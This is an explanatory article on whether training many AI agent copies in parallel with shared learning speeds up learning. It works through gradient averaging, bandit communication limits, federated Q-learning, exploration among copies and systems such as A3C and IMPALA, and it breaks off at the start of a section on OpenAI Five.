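# Training many AI agents in parallel with shared learning, and whether it speeds progress in machine intelligence

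## What parallel agents share and what counts as a speed-up

Parallel training with shared learning means running many copies of one AI system at the same time, letting each gather its own experience, and combining the results into one system that every copy can then use. Engineers use it to train programs that play video games, robots that pick up objects, and the large language models behind chatbots. The approach is attractive because a trained program stores its skill as numbers, which a computer can copy, whereas a person who can ride a bicycle can't hand that skill to anyone else. It is hard to say how much this speeds up learning, because the answer depends on what the copies send one another and on what counts as faster.

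### Learning by trial and learning from examples

Take a small machine that tosses a ball into a bin. A sensor measures the distance to the bin, the machine picks a launch speed, and the ball goes in or misses. The program in control is an *agent*: it observes an *environment* (here, a room with a bin), acts in it, and can learn from the results. One toss is an *episode*, and the record of it (distance, speed, hit or miss) is a piece of *experience*. The rule that turns a distance into a speed is the *policy*. For this machine it can be as short as

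average speed = a + b × distance

where a and b are the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that hold whatever the machine has learned. In most current systems the policy is a neural network with anything from thousands to trillions of parameters, also called weights or connection strengths. They do the same job as a and b.

In *reinforcement learning* the agent learns by trial and error from a score called the reward, say 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A machine that always threw at the same speed would never find a better one, so it adds random variation to each throw. Suppose a is 2.2 and b is 1. With the bin 2 metres away, the average speed is 2.2 + 1 × 2 = 4.2 metres per second, and the variation has a standard deviation of 0.2. Four balls in ten currently go in, so the average reward is 0.4. One ball leaves at 4.4 metres per second and goes in. A standard learning rule, the policy gradient,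 multiplies the reward's excess over the average (1 − 0.4 = 0.6) by the throw's departure from the average speed divided by the square of the standard deviation (0.2 ÷ 0.04 = 5). That gives 3 for a. It gives 6 for b, because b is multiplied by the distance, which is 2. These two numbers are the *gradient*, the direction in which training would change the parameters. Adding a hundredth of each raises a to 2.23 and b to 1.06, which raises the average speed to 4.35 metres per second.

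A gradient computed from a single throw is noisy because that throw might have been lucky, so training usually computes the gradient from a batch of many throws.

*Imitation learning* uses no reward. A person makes good throws, the machine records the distances and speeds, and training adjusts a and b until the policy's speeds match the person's. The gradient now comes from the difference between the two speeds. Neural networks learn the same way. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, describes a training step that changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Imitation gets a machine past the stage where nearly every ball misses, but it gives no information about throws the person never made.

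### Three ways of sharing

Now put ten of these machines in ten rooms.

The machines can pool their experience. Each machine serves only as an *actor*, gathering throws and sending the records to a common store, the buffer. One program, the *learner*, computes updates from the whole buffer and sends new parameters back. The records contain three numbers per throw, so the traffic grows with the number of throws. The machines don't have to be identical. A machine running an older policy can contribute, and so can a person, provided the records mean the same thing in every room. Pooling introduces *staleness*, meaning that some throws in the buffer come from a policy the learner has since changed. The rule worked through above assumes throws from the current policy, so the learner has to correct for the mismatch or use a method that tolerates it.

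The ten machines can also keep their records local and average their gradients. Each machine computes a gradient from its own throws and sends it out, and all ten apply the average. Each message holds one number per parameter, however many throws it summarizes. If the batches are of equal size, the average is exactly the gradient that a single machine would have computed from all the throws together. This holds only if all ten machines had the same policy with the same parameter values when they computed their gradients. A gradient gives a direction for changing the parameters from their current values, and that direction can be wrong for a machine with different values. Strict gradient averaging therefore needs *copies*, which are agents running the same parameters.

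Finally, the machines can send the parameters themselves. The simpler option is to copy the best machine's a and b to the other nine, which need the same form of policy and similar hardware, and which lose whatever they had learned on their own. Averaging the parameters is an attempt to keep something from all ten. If the machines start from the same values and each takes a single step of the same size, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same result as averaging their gradients. If they train apart for a week first, they send less data, but the two results are no longer guaranteed to match. Suppose the machines also choose their launch angle. At a given speed, a ball thrown at 30 degrees lands as far away as one thrown at 60, so one machine may settle on 30 and another on 60, and both hit the bin. The average is 45 degrees, which sends the ball about 15 per cent too far. Anyone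 who merges separately trained models has to deal with some version of this problem.

Which message is smallest depends on the policy. Say the tossing machine has a camera that takes fifty frames per throw at 30 kilobytes each, and a network of a million parameters at four bytes each. A throw takes up 1.5 megabytes and a gradient 4 megabytes, so a gradient is smaller than the data from three or more throws. For a large language model, the episodes are smaller than the gradient. With a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one gradient takes up 2 terabytes, while a million episodes of text at 40 kilobytes each take up 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth as much.

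### Speed-up, efficiency and the bill in throws

*Speed-up* is the time one agent needs to reach a fixed performance, divided by the time N agents need. *Parallel efficiency* is the speed-up divided by N, and a value of 1 means that nothing is lost. Suppose a throw takes ten seconds and that one machine reaches nine hits in ten after 180 updates, each computed from 20 throws. That makes 3,600 throws and ten hours. Several machines would work in *rounds*, in which each gathers some throws, shares what it has and updates. Here are some invented but consistent outcomes:

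| Machines | Throws per machine per round | Rounds | Time | Speed-up | Efficiency | Total throws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 180 | 10 hours | 1 | 1 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 2 | 180 | 1 hour | 10 | 1 | 3,600 |
| 10, each idle for 20 seconds per round | 2 | 180 | 2 hours | 5 | 0.5 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4 | 180 | 2 hours | 5 | 0.5 | 7,200 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 60 | 10 minutes | 60 | 0.03 | 120,000 |

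Two of the ten-machine arrangements have a speed-up of 5, for different reasons. In one, the machines spend half of each round waiting for the slowest of them. In the other, they never stop throwing, but they gather twice the experience the learning required. Parallel agents mostly save time in this second way, by using more experience. In a simulator, the extra throws use some computing. With real machines, they cause wear and require supervision and somebody to fetch the balls, so a speed-up published without the total experience leaves out much of what the training required.

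The limit is different with 2,000 machines, because a batch of 20 throws can use at most 20 of them and a round can't be shorter than one throw. Using more machines requires a larger batch, which helps only if larger batches reduce the number of rounds. (The table assumes that they do, from 180 to 60.) A faster computer can shorten a simulated throw but not a physical one.

The measured speed-up also depends on the target success rate and on how the single machine is tuned. Ten machines may reach a 50% success rate eight times sooner than one machine, but a 90% success rate only five times sooner. If an engineer tunes the training settings for ten machines and then uses the same settings for one, the single machine will look slower than it needs to be, which exaggerates the speed-up.

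### Why N gradients don't make learning N times faster

Larger batches help because they reduce noise in the gradient. Each machine's gradient for one parameter is the true value G plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors of N machines are independent, their sum has variance Nσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides the variance by N². The variance of the average is therefore Nσ²/N² = σ²/N, which is a hundredth of σ² for a hundred machines.

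Using a hundred machines speeds up learning by less than a hundred times. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so a hundred machines make the gradient only ten times as accurate. A more serious problem is that extra accuracy soon stops helping. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and one machine's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A single machine then moves the parameter the wrong way 37 per cent of the time. Averaging nine machines reduces this to 16 per cent, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.04 per cent. Going on to ten thousand machines corrects almost nothing, because almost every step already goes the right way. The policy still has to improve over a series of steps, because even an exact gradient only describes the slope at the current parameters, and a step that is too long overshoots. The *critical batch size* is the amount of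 experience per update beyond which adding more saves few further updates.

The errors are seldom fully independent, either. If all the machines have the same miscalibrated distance sensor, their gradients share an error that averaging cannot remove. When the errors of any two machines have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²((1 − ρ)/N + ρ), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.1, the average over a thousand machines has a slightly higher variance than the average over ten independent ones.

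Adding machines helps almost in proportion to their number in one situation, when successes are rare. If the bin is so far away that only one throw in a thousand goes in, the plain rule yields a gradient of zero until there is a hit, even when averaged over many throws. A thousand machines have a 63 per cent chance of at least one hit in their first ten-second round. A single machine would need almost three hours of throwing for the same chance. Parallel agents are very good at finding rare successes, and after that at reducing gradient noise until it no longer matters.

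### Hinton's argument about digital copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, makes the best-known case for sharing among copies in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* He argues that digital hardware can run the same model in many places, so thousands of identical agents can study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. A brain's connection strengths are useful only in that brain, so people must teach by having the pupil mimic the teacher, which Hinton calls slow and painful. The equivalent for neural networks, training one model to reproduce another's outputs, is called *distillation*. Hinton says averaging is why chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person.

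Hinton put numbers on the contrast in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second. Copies of a network with a trillion weights transfer "trillions of bits a second", which he said makes them "billions of times better" at sharing. The abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol puts the advantage at millions of times instead of billions. The gap suggests that neither figure came from a careful calculation.

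His figure for speech, 10 bits a second, is somewhat low. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, with little difference between them. A bit here is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely syllables comes next. The 17 languages in the study carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, but speakers of languages with more bits per syllable say fewer syllables a second (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). Replacing 10 with 39 barely affects the argument, because a trillion bits a second would still be about 26 billion times the rate of speech.

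CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits of information". That figure is, if anything, too low as a measure of traffic, since each number usually takes up about 16 bits, but it is far too high as a measure of knowledge. A copy computes its gradient from the new data and from parameters that all the copies already have, so the gradient can't give the other copies more information about the world than the new data contained. If the tossing machine had a network with a trillion parameters and threw one ball, the result would provide at most one bit of information, hit or miss, but the gradient would still contain a trillion numbers.

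A similar calculation for text gives a better idea of what the copies gain. Suppose a thousand copies read a thousand words each between two exchanges. At about one and a half syllables a word and the CNRS range of bits per syllable, a million words of English hold roughly ten million bits, less whatever the network could already predict. So the exchange passes on at most one bit for every hundred thousand numbers sent. If reading and exchanging took ten seconds, the copies would be sharing up to a million bits a second, about 26,000 times the rate of speech. That is still an enormous advantage, and Hinton is right that people have nothing like it, since each copy reads a thousand words and gets the benefit of a million. But the size of the advantage depends on how fast the copies take in new data, not on the number of connections. A thousand tossing machines, each reporting one hit or miss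 every ten seconds, produce at most 100 bits a second, about two and a half times the rate of speech.

OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an essay on a South Korean news site, raises other objections. One is that copies on different hardware don't compute exactly the same results, because chips round numbers slightly differently. This is true but minor, since a system can send every copy the same averaged values after each round. Another is that one server's data may call for raising a weight while another's calls for lowering it. Averaging helps if the disagreement is noise, but if it reflects a real difference between two tasks, the average may suit neither, and an agent can get worse at its own task by learning from the others, which researchers call *negative transfer*. The essay's main complaint is that Hinton's wording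 suggests chatbots learn from their users on the spot, when companies in fact do most of the training before release. That is a fair criticism of the impression he gives, but it doesn't undermine his description of training. It is more relevant to proposals such as Ilya Sutskever's, in which deployed copies would learn on the job.

### Faster runs and faster progress

Hinton argues from the way copies share what they learn to a forecast that machines may soon be much more intelligent than people. This involves two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a training run finishes sooner when more agents take part, which speed-up and parallel efficiency measure directly. The second concerns *collective progress*, which is how much the best systems in the field improve per calendar year.

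The first can be true while the second hardly changes. Suppose a team spends 100 days on each new version of the tossing machine, ten of them on training and the rest on design, building and testing. Ten machines working at perfect efficiency cut the training to one day and the project to 91, so new versions arrive 1.1 times as fast. The team has also used ten machines on one design, when it could have tried ten designs on one machine each. But if long training runs kept the team from trying more ideas, shorter runs could be worth much more than the nine days saved. Which case applies to a given field depends on what its researchers spend their time waiting for, and a speed-up measured on a single training run doesn't show that.

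## Many players testing the same slot machines: how communication limits the gain

A row of slot machines is the simplest case in which mathematicians have proved how much a team of learners gains over a single learner. Each machine pays out with a fixed, unknown probability, and the players have to find the one that pays most often. This is called the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A company choosing among website designs or a hospital choosing among treatments faces the same problem. There is no neural network to train, so the gain for a team of k players depends only on how often they pull the levers and how often they share the results.

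### Close contests and adaptive players

After m pulls of a machine that pays out about half the time, the observed payout rate is typically off by about 0.5/√m. The number of pulls needed to tell two such machines apart is therefore proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between their payout rates. If one pays out 60 per cent of the time and the other 40, about 50 pulls of each are enough. If the rates are 51 and 49 per cent, it takes about 5,000 pulls of each.

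A good player drops clearly bad machines after a few pulls and saves long comparisons for close rivals, rather than pulling every machine 5,000 times. Her total number of pulls is roughly the sum of 1/Δ² over all the machines except the best, where Δ is each machine's gap to the best. This strategy is *adaptive*, meaning that earlier results determine later pulls. Pulling every machine equally often would take far more pulls, but a team of k players could easily split them evenly and combine the results at the end. Adaptive play is harder to share because each player's next pull should depend on what the others have just found.

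### One exchange of results

Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied k players who may exchange results only once, at the end. They proved that the team can be faster than the best single player by a factor of order √k, and that in general no method does better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 players are about 10 times faster instead of 100.

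The proof uses a difficult case with 10,000 machines, of which one pays 51 per cent of the time, another pays 49 per cent, and the rest never pay. Ignoring small constant factors, a single player needs 10,000 pulls to find the two that pay and another 10,000 to tell which is better. If 100 players report every result immediately, they can search 100 machines each. Once the two good machines are found, each player pulls them another 100 times. Each player therefore makes a hundredth as many pulls as the single player.

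If the same players can't talk until the end, 100 pulls each are nearly useless. Each player has a 1 per cent chance of trying the 51 per cent machine, so about one player finds it, and that player has fewer than 100 pulls left for a comparison that takes 10,000. The other 99 keep pulling machines that never pay because they can't learn of the discovery. With 1,000 pulls each, about ten players find the machine, and together they can give it up to 10,000 pulls. The team therefore needs about 1,000 pulls per player, a tenth of what the single player needs.

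In the method that reaches a gain of √k, each player chooses a random subset of the machines, containing a fraction of order 1/√k of them. The player spends half the available time finding the best machine in the subset and the other half pulling that machine again, then reports its name and average payout. Each player has a chance of order 1/√k of having the best machine overall in its subset and identifying it, so about √k of the k players nominate that machine, and their combined pulls are enough to compare it with the other nominees. Smaller subsets don't work, because if each player took only 1/k of the machines, only one player would have the best one. That player might also have the second-best machine, and would then need almost as many pulls as a player testing every machine alone.

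Hillel and colleagues did not try to tighten the constants in their √k result. Their bound on pulls per player is 24/√k times the bound for one player, so it guarantees a gain only for teams of more than 576. "About 10 for 100 players" therefore describes how the gain grows and isn't a forecast for a team of 100. They also point out that the difficulty disappears if the team only wants a guarantee for the worst possible row, in which the machines are nearly tied. An adaptive player has little to gain there, so the team can divide equal numbers of pulls and still get almost the full speed-up.

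### What each further exchange adds

When the players can communicate several times, they can eliminate machines together. In the multi-round algorithm of Hillel and colleagues, all players pull every remaining machine equally often, pool their averages, and discard any machine whose average is below the best by more than a threshold. The threshold starts at one half and halves every round. Each halving quadruples the total pulls required for each surviving machine, but fewer machines survive. If the team will accept any machine within ε of the best, it needs at most 1 + log₂(1/ε) exchanges, with the logarithm rounded up, which gives 8 for an ε of 0.01 and 11 for 0.001. With k players, the speed-up is then of order k, so about 100 for 100 players, again up to constants.

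Hillel's group didn't know whether two exchanges were better than one when ε is very small. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that they are. For a team with a fixed time limit, R rounds give a speed-up of about k^((R−1)/R), where R is the number of exchanges plus one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the formula gives these values:

| Exchanges | Speed-up, 100 players | Parallel efficiency | Speed-up, 10,000 players | Parallel efficiency |
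| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.22 | 464 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.40 | 1,585 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 63 | 0.63 | 3,981 | 0.40 |

A bigger team wastes more of its effort between exchanges. 10,000 players need ten rounds to be as efficient as 100 players are in five. Tao and colleagues also proved that k players need at least on the order of ln k/ln ln k rounds to get nearly full speed-up, and they gave an algorithm that needs about ln k. For a million players, those formulas give about 5 and 14, so the number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the team.

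If the team has no deadline and must continue until it is sure which machine is best, the number of rounds grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best machines. The players don't know Δ beforehand, so when two machines look tied, they can't tell from the pulls so far whether the gap is small or even smaller, and they need another round.

More recent theorems extend these limits. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) applies the lower bound on rounds to other questions, such as finding the best ten machines or all machines above a given payout rate, and adds an algorithm that almost matches it. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) considers the size of the message for a player who wants to lose as little money as possible while learning. Near-optimal play requires a number of bits proportional to the number of machines,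 and a learner that carries W bits from one batch of pulls to the next can carry at most B × W bits across B batches. With 1,000 machines and 20 bits carried between batches, the player therefore needs about 50 batches, ignoring constant factors.

Small teams that frequently exchange results can learn faster nearly in proportion to their size. In *Distributed Linear Bandits for Freshness-Aware Preprocessing in MEC-Enabled Digital Twin Networks* (2026), network servers had to find the best of several ways to preprocess data. One server took about 7,323 rounds on average. Two took 3,746, four took 1,943 and eight took 1,052, for speed-ups of 1.95, 3.8 and 7.0. Efficiency, the speed-up divided by the number of servers, fell from 0.98 with two servers to 0.87 with eight, and the paper suggests delayed sharing as one reason.

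### The serial floor

Suppose learning needs at least R rounds and each round lasts time H, which is at least the length of one trial. Each round depends on the results of earlier ones, so the rounds can't run in parallel, and learning takes at least R × H however many agents there are.

This also limits the speed-up. One agent that needs E trials of length H takes E × H. A team that needs at least R rounds takes at least R × H, so it can be at most E/R times faster. With 10,000 trials and 8 rounds, the limit is 1,250, and agents beyond that number add no further speed-up. The 2,000 tossing machines in the earlier table had already reached their minimum time of ten minutes.

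The floor's practical effect depends almost entirely on H. Eight rounds of a website test that returns results in an hour take a working day. Eight rounds of a crop trial with one harvest a year take eight years, however many fields the farmers plant. Language models that practise on software tasks lasting hours have the same kind of floor. The crop trial can finish sooner only if it needs fewer rounds. Extra agents can sometimes reduce the number of rounds, but the resources this takes depend on how many steps a trial has.

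### Trials with many steps

Pulling a lever is a single step, but most tasks require a series of steps, and an early mistake can prevent an agent from reaching the later ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that for some tasks with L steps per episode, a learner must deploy a new policy a number of times proportional to L, up to a logarithmic factor, even when each deployment can gather a very large batch of episodes.

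To see why, suppose a combination lock has 60 dials in a row with ten positions each, and a wrong setting ends the attempt. If a million agents guess at random, about one of them gets past the first six dials, since the chance is one in a million. Once that agent shares its result, all the agents can set those six dials correctly and guess the next six in the next deployment. The lock opens after about ten deployments. Ten million agents would get through seven dials at a time and need nine deployments, only one fewer.

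Huang and colleagues describe this as an "information boundary" that each deployment can push forward by only a few steps. In their medical example, patients may refuse to continue a multi-stage treatment if the first stage fails, so doctors get little data on the second. Similarly, in the video game Breakout, no beginner sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

The bound is for the worst case. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments may be enough if episodes can start from states all over the task. Programmers can often arrange that in a simulator by starting the game halfway through, but a doctor can't choose the condition a patient starts in. The bound also assumes that batches aren't astronomically large, because 10⁶⁰ agents could open the lock in one deployment.

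*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) shows that a team with A possible actions per step and only ρ rounds, where ρ is smaller than L, needs at least on the order of A^(L/ρ)/ρ agents. For the lock, ten rounds require about 100,000 agents and five rounds require 200 billion, so halving the number of rounds takes two million times as many agents. The paper also proves that with exactly L rounds, a number of agents that doesn't grow exponentially is enough, but that number is proportional to the sixth power of the number of states times the sixth power of L. For a task with 60 states, 60 steps and ten actions, this comes to about 2 × 10²² agents, before allowing for the desired accuracy. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle but is not practical for planning a team.

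### Averaging what the agents have learned

Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023) proved in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning* that K agents can learn a many-step task with each using 1/K of the experience that one agent would need alone. The theorem assumes that the agents already visit everything they need to learn about, and concerns how fast they can learn from that experience. This is consistent with the deployment bounds, since the lock is hard because agents can't get that experience.

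In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (say 0.9) for every step of delay. After each action, the agent moves the entry slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times the largest entry for the state it reached. In *federated* Q-learning, each agent does this on its own table, and now and then a server averages the tables and sends the result back. Woo and colleagues showed that the experience each agent needs to get every entry right to within ε is at most of order

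1 / (K × μ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

where μ is the share of time that the agents, taken together, spend on the rarest combination of state and action. Doubling K halves the requirement.

The theorem requires all agents to act in the same environment, which must be small enough for a table. Each agent follows a fixed way of behaving, and together they must keep returning to every state and trying every action there. They must also average often enough, with fewer updates allowed between averages as K rises. The formula leaves out an initial phase whose length doesn't shrink as K rises and eventually grows. If γ is 0.9, values range from 0 to 10 and the tolerated error is 0.1, the guarantee stops improving at roughly 1,000 agents, ignoring constant factors. More agents might still help, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

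Frequent averaging matters because Q-learning picks the largest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. If 100 agents each pick their larger estimate and then average, the result is still about 0.5, because they share the same upward bias. If they average their estimates before picking, the typical error of each falls to 0.1 and the bias to about 0.06. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this effect to give a lower bound on the communication needed by any federated Q-learning algorithm with a linear speed-up. The book credits Salgia and Chi (2024) with an algorithm that needs no more communication than the bound requires.

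The gain also depends on how the server averages the agents' tables. Suppose one agent in ten tries a certain lever and learns that it is worth 1, while the other nine still have 0 in their tables. The plain average is 0.1, and in the worst case this dilution cancels the whole gain from having K agents. Woo and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to agents that had visited the entry more often, which requires agents to send the number of visits along with each entry. With this weighting, agents can usefully specialise, because only some of them have to visit each part of the environment.

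Results from 2025 loosen some of these limits and tighten others. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning*, considered agents that choose their own actions while learning, in tasks where the best action is clearly better than the others. The reward lost while learning then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, instead of its square root, and the agents need less communication than earlier bounds allowed for. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), on a close relative of Q-learning, describes the linear speed-up as "not unconditional". No number of agents can learn faster than the same algorithm would without noise, and the same limit applies with exact gradients. Some error also remains because each agent's successive observations resemble each other.

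### Why copies should explore differently

In the lock example, the million agents guessed independently. If they had all tried the same combination, they would have learned only as much as one agent. Copies of a single program can easily duplicate each other's work in this way. Many learning algorithms are *optimistic*, meaning that the agent values each option as highly as the data so far allow and then takes the one with the highest value. This helps a single agent because it favours the options the agent has tried least. But the rule involves no chance, so agents that share all their data make the same choice. Huang and colleagues found a related effect, in which teams that follow one fixed, non-random policy per deployment need a number of deployments proportional to d × L instead of L, where d is the number of features that describe the task.

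In *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Dimakopoulou and Van Roy measured the waste in a simulation with ten corridors, each five steps long with an unknown prize at the end. The agents set off at random times, shared every result at once, and couldn't change corridors on the way. The optimistic agents all walked into the corridor with the most uncertain prize until enough of them had reported back, then all switched to the next. It took 100,000 of these agents to match the average performance of 100 agents that spread out.

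Adding randomness can make things worse. In another simulation, agents started in the middle of a line of 100 positions and had to reach one end to learn which end had the prize. Some of the agents drew a new random guess about the prize at every step, so they kept turning round. A walker who flips a coin at each step needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach an end, but these agents had 150, and adding more of them didn't help.

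Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's remedy, *seed sampling*, has each agent draw its random numbers once, at the start, and keep them. The agent uses these numbers (its seed) to guess what the shared data don't show. Agents with different seeds make different guesses about where the prize is, so they explore in different directions. Because its seed doesn't change, an agent keeps to its plan until new data from another agent change its guess. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested seeding on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where a large enough team earned high rewards within 20 seconds of learning. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) studies teams that randomise their estimates of future reward directly, which takes less computation than having every agent model its whole environment.

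The thousandfold difference arose in the corridors, a problem that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy designed to expose the flaw. On the line of 100 positions, the optimistic agents did well even though they all went the same way, because reaching either end was enough to locate the prize. In a less contrived test, 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Compared with the seeded agents, the optimistic agents lost about 50 per cent more reward, and the agents that drew a new guess at every step lost 191 per cent more.

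## Many copies in simulated games and simulated robots

The proofs for slot machines and tables don't apply to large neural networks, so researchers have had to measure how much parallel copies help. They have done most of this work in video games and simulated robots, where adding a copy requires only more computing power. The best-known experiment of 2016 ran 16 copies of a game at once, and in 2019 OpenAI was running well over 100,000.

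### Sixteen copies on one computer

Successive screens of a game look almost the same, and a neural network that learns while it plays adjusts the same weights for every screen. A long run of similar screens can therefore spoil what the network has learned about the rest of the game, a problem that a table doesn't have. DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned Atari games by Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, avoided this by storing its experience and training on random samples from it. This works only with learning methods that can use data generated by earlier versions of the network.

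Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that parallel copies can replace the store of past experience. They ran up to 16 copies of a game on one computer, each in its own processor thread. The copies are at different points in the game at any moment, so their updates together cover a mix of situations, which makes training steadier. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, gives the same explanation.

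The most successful of their methods was *asynchronous advantage actor-critic*, or A3C. Its network outputs a policy and an estimate of the current situation's *value*, the total reward the agent can expect from then on. After a few moves, a thread compares the rewards it has received with that estimate. It uses the difference the way the tossing machine used the excess over the average reward. The thread then computes a gradient and applies it to parameters that all the threads share, without waiting for the others.

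Mnih and colleagues timed how long each method took to reach a fixed score, averaged over seven Atari games:

| Threads | A3C speed-up | A3C efficiency | One-step Q-learning speed-up | One-step Q-learning efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 6.3 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 0.86 | 13.3 | 1.66 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 0.78 | 24.1 | 1.51 |

Threads that only divide up the same work should not reach an efficiency of 1.5. One-step Q-learning often needed less total experience with more threads, and Mnih and colleagues believe that parallel threads reduce a bias in methods that look only one step ahead. The single-thread baseline was also weak, because one thread with no store of past experience learns from the repetitive data that parallel copies avoid. Part of the 24-fold gain therefore comes from removing that handicap. A3C's 12.5-fold gain came mostly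 from playing more frames per hour, and is a better guide to how much 16 copies speed up learning.

After four days on 16 processor cores, A3C averaged 497 per cent of a human player's score over 57 games, compared with 122 per cent for DQN after eight days on a graphics processor. A few games with very high scores raise these averages. A3C's median was 117 per cent, below the 128 per cent of the best DQN variant at the time.

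### Separating the players from the learner

A3C is awkward to spread over hundreds of machines because every worker has to send gradients as large as the network itself. Each worker also computes its gradients in small pieces, which underuses a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that works best on thousands of identical calculations at once. An alternative, batched A2C, uses one GPU to choose the moves for all the copies together, but each step then takes as long as the slowest copy.

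*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) instead pooled experience from many actors in one learner. Each actor fetches the latest parameters, plays a fixed number of steps, and sends the learner a record of its play, including the probability with which it chose each move. The learner combines the records into one large batch, which a GPU can process efficiently. No actor waits for another, but the parameters that produced a record may be several updates old by the time the learner uses it.

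Their correction for this staleness, *V-trace*, compares the two policies move by move. Suppose the actor went left with a probability of 0.5, and the learner's newer policy would do so with a probability of 0.25. Going left is then twice as common in the data as it should be, so the learner gives that move a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the newer policy gives a move a higher probability than the actor did, the weight is above 1, and V-trace lowers it to 1. Without this cap, ten moves in a row with a weight of 3 each would have a combined weight of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and would far outweigh everything else in the batch.

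The learner uses the weights to calculate a new target for the value of the situation where the record starts. Writing V₀, V₁, V₂ for the current value estimates, r₀, r₁ for the rewards and w₀, w₁ for the capped weights, the target for a two-step record is

V₀ + w₀ × (r₀ + γV₁ − V₀) + γ × w₀ × w₁ × (r₁ + γV₂ − V₁)

where γ is the discount factor. Each bracket is a surprise, the amount by which one step turned out better than the estimate. Say γ is 0.9, the estimates are 2, 3 and 0, and the rewards are 0 and 5. The first surprise is 0 + 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 and the second is 5 + 0 − 3 = 2. With no correction, the target would be 2 + 0.7 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.5. If the first move has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, the target is 2 + 0.35 + 0.9 = 3.25. The good result counts for less because the newer policy would reach it less often. The same weights scale the policy's own gradient. When the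 two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the correction disappears.

The cap also introduces an error, because the learner then estimates the value of a policy somewhere between the actor's and its own. This error did less harm than leaving staleness uncorrected when Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in a three-dimensional game world. The average score on a laser tag task was 31.3 with V-trace and 5.0 with no correction, and on an exploration task it was 229 with V-trace and 95 without. When they made the data staler by drawing half of each batch from a store of old experience, scores on all five tasks rose with V-trace and fell with no correction. A simpler correction that ignores the effect of earlier moves was slightly better than V-trace on two tasks when the data were fresh, so having some correction seems to matter more than its exact form.

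With 500 processor cores and one GPU, IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second. On a set of 30 tasks, it took about 10 hours to reach a performance that A3C approached after seven and a half days. The two systems used different methods and hardware, so this 18-fold difference isn't a speed-up as defined earlier. Comparing one learner GPU with eight gives a cleaner measure. Eight GPUs reached the same final performance as one after the same number of frames, but processed the frames seven times as fast, an efficiency of almost 0.9.

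Espeholt and colleagues also tested whether one network could learn from all the tasks together. On the 30 tasks, the shared network scored 46.5 per cent of human performance, compared with 44.5 per cent for 30 separate networks. Sharing worked much worse across 57 Atari games, which look and work very differently from one another. One shared network averaged 177 per cent of human performance, while separate networks, each trained on many copies of a single game, averaged 958 per cent.

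### 45,000 years of Dota

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chooses about 20,000 actions per game, whereas a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. It learned by playing against itself, without imitating human games.

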